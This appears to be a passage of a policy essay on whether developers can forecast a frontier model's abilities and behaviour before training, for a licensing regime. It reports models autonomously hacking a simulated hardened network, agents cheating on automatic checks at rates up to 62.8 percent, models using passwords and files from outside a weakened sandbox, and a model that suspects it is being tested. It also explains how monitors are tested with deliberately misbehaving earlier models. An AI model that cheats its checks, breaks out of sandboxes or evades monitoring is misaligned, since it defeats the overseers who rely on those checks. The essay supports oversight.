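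Some of that gap may come from changes in the scale. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can move old scores by a few points. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166 as of 23 October. GPT-6 Astra moved from 166 in Lee to 169 in November. If recalculation raised all the top scores by two or three points, Fable 5.2 beat the trend by only about half as much as it seemed to. This is another reason for a licence to specify the tests and the scoring in advance.

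The trend did fairly well, but it is of limited help with a particular application. The interval is almost ten points wide, equal to about eight months of progress. The trend also describes the best model from any company, which a developer's next model may not be.

Forecasts based on past trends are much less accurate when the training method changes. According to Epoch AI, progress on the index nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A forecaster extending the old rate from that month's leading score of 128 would have expected a score of about 148 in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed that score in August 2025. Progress on a separate measure from METR, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

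The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and training on tasks with checkable results. Developers could not have foreseen it from small trials of the older method. A developer that plans to use a new method should therefore say so in its application, and the regulator should widen the forecast range even if the developer's past forecasts were accurate.

A single index also hides large differences between a model's abilities in different fields. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where the older Fable 5.1 scored higher. A model with a high score also does not always do ordinary work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

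### How well people forecast

Forecasts based on judgement have been less accurate than those based on trend lines. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well.

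Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, forecast that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September of that year. His forecast was off by 62 points over about a year and a half, while Pimpale and colleagues found errors of 8 to 20 points over much shorter periods.

Forecasting errors do not all run in the same direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75 percent in July 2026. So a regulator cannot correct every developer's forecasts by the same amount.

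### A hacking test that went from never to always

The biggest recent surprise was in hacking, one of the abilities a licence would be meant to cover. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built to test hacking, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every attempt to take over the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, without human help.

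Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation. The result shows a large gain in ability within a few months, but it does not show that an ordinary customer could break into a well-defended company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

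Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 on the general index and GPT-6 Astra at 166, a difference of about three and a half months at the usual pace of progress. A forecaster could have predicted Astra's score almost perfectly without foreseeing that success on the hardest hacking test would rise from zero to 100 percent.

Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute's specialists also wrongly expected this test to last "for a lot longer", even though they had consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre while building their harder tests. They had a finished earlier model to examine, which is more than a developer would have for the model it was about to train.

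There had been some warning in April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. A series of increasingly difficult tests is more informative than one hard test, because a regulator can see models approaching the dangerous level. Evaluators can also record how far a model gets before it fails. The forecast for a model that reaches step 80 of 100 should be very different from the forecast for one that stops at step three, even though both score zero.

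### Propensities

A model causes harm by itself only if it is both able to do something dangerous and inclined to do it. Nobody has a scaling law for inclination. Behaviour depends mostly on the later stages of training, and a developer may not have decided exactly what those will involve when it applies for a licence.

Cheating is an example of behavior that is hard to predict before training. Much of a model's later training rewards it for passing automatic checks, such as tests of a computer program. The model may learn to write good programs or to trick the checks. The result depends on how well the developer designed thousands of tasks. Small trial models are a poor guide, since a weak model may behave honestly only because it can't find a way to cheat.

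In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The cheating rates varied widely.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 percent |
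| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

Google's two models differed by a factor of almost eight, so a regulator can learn little about a model from knowing who made it. The two belong to different generations, and Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, so the comparison does not show how much two similar models would differ. But a developer's next model usually differs from its last in several ways at once, so a regulator would face the same difficulty.

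Anthropic's models show a similar spread. The company tested whether its models would use passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed space for running software. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and Claude Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

Suppose Anthropic had needed to forecast Mythos 5.2's rate before training it. Opus 5.5's rate would have been an almost exact forecast, while the rate of Mythos 5, the model's namesake, would have been about 13 times too high. Anthropic could have learned which comparison was better only by testing the finished model. The worse forecast would have erred on the side of caution, but a developer whose last model behaved well could forecast too low a rate.

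Anthropic may have reduced the rate on purpose, since developers see these test results and try to fix the problems they find. A developer that knows how it will change the training therefore has some reason to expect a lower rate than last time, but it would be predicting that its own fix will work. Mythos 5.2 also often suspects that it is being tested, so its low rate may not carry over to real use.

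A regulator could reasonably decide not to rely on any forecast of good behaviour. The developer's application would assume that the new model will cheat and test its limits at least as often as its worst recent model, and would explain why the test environment would still contain the new model. The safety case would then depend on equipment and procedures, which people can inspect before training, rather than on the model's character.

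### The developer's own safeguards

A regulator can inspect most of the safeguards before the main run begins. It can also gain confidence in them by repeating its tests cheaply, whereas nobody can gain similar confidence in a model by training it hundreds of times. Suppose the regulator stages 30 attempts to smuggle data out of the company, and the security staff catch all of them. The staff might still miss up to about 10 percent of such attempts, because at that rate they would catch 30 in a row about 4 percent of the time. If they caught 300 in a row, the regulator could rule out a miss rate much above 1 percent.

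A developer can test its monitoring software by instructing an earlier model to misbehave, such as by hiding a fault in a program or copying a file it should not touch. The developer then counts how often the software raises an alarm. The results are evidence of how well the monitoring works against models of that ability. A more capable model might find a method that the earlier one could not, so if the software catches 95 percent of the old model's attempts, that rate is best treated as an upper limit on what to expect with the new one.

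Security has the same weakness. A developer might hire excellent human hackers to attack its network in June and fix everything they find. If a new model can take over a hardened network for about $50, both the thieves outside the company and the model inside it may be more dangerous than the June test allowed for. The developer needs to leave a safety margin and test again when a stronger model is available to attack the network.

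Stopping rules are the least certain of the safeguards, because a regulator can check their wording but not whether a company will be willing to obey them late in an expensive run. The company's past conduct is only a modest guide. The best evidence is that someone outside the company has the legal power to halt the run, which a regulator can confirm without predicting what the company will do.

### How far earlier models can stand in for the next one

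Supporters of a pre-training licence can rightly argue that developers can predict some things about a model before it exists. To forecast the noise from a new highway for an impact statement, an engineer measures the noise beside existing highways. Developers can similarly make forecasts from small trial runs and earlier models, and some of these forecasts have been very accurate.

The comparison holds best when the new model is similar to existing ones. A highway engineer usually works within the range of existing highways, but a frontier developer is trying to go beyond every existing model, so the evidence is weakest for the runs that a regulator would most want to understand. Even familiar projects can differ in the respect that matters, as the audit of Spanish wind farms showed.

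A developer can improve the evidence by scaling up in smaller steps. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that frontier developers might need to avoid large jumps in capability between model generations. They presented this as a safety measure, but it would also make forecasts more reliable. A developer whose last model used a third of the planned computation has to extrapolate much less than one that relies on trials 10,000 times smaller.

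Developers that trail the frontier have better evidence about their planned models than the leaders have about theirs. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. A developer planning such a model can cite closed models of similar ability that people have already used for half a year. A regulator could accept a shorter forecast from that developer, although it might demand more on other points because nobody can withdraw published weights.

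Earlier models are also better evidence of what a new model will be able to do than of what it won't. If a developer's last model could help a novice attack a company, a larger model trained in much the same way almost certainly will too, unless safeguards prevent it. But the larger model might be able to help even if the last one could not. Evidence from earlier models can therefore justify a precaution much more easily than it can justify omitting one. For much the same reason, Anderljung and colleagues wanted precautions to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous.

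The table applies these distinctions to claims that a developer might make in an application.

| Claim | Evidence available before training | Confidence it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| The main run will end with a loss close to the forecast | Small trial runs and a scaling law | High, if the data and method match the trials |
| The model's average test score will fall within a stated range | Trial runs, earlier models and the industry trend | Moderate, and lower after a change of method |
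| The model will have the dangerous abilities of the last one | Tests of the last model | High |
| The model will lack a named dangerous ability | Graded tests of earlier models, including how far they got | Low at the frontier, higher for a model that will only match existing ones |
| The model will seldom cheat or break out of a sandbox | Rates for earlier models and the plan for later training | Low |
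| A named class of attacker cannot copy the weights | Inspections and staged break-ins | Fairly high, until attackers get a much stronger model |
| Staff can shut down the run quickly | Drills with an earlier model | High while the model stays on the developer's computers |
| Monitoring will catch misbehaviour | Drills in which an earlier model misbehaves on instruction | Moderate, and lower if the model exceeds its forecast |
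| The developer will obey its stopping rules | Wording of the rules, past conduct and the regulator's powers | Low, unless somebody outside the company can enforce them |
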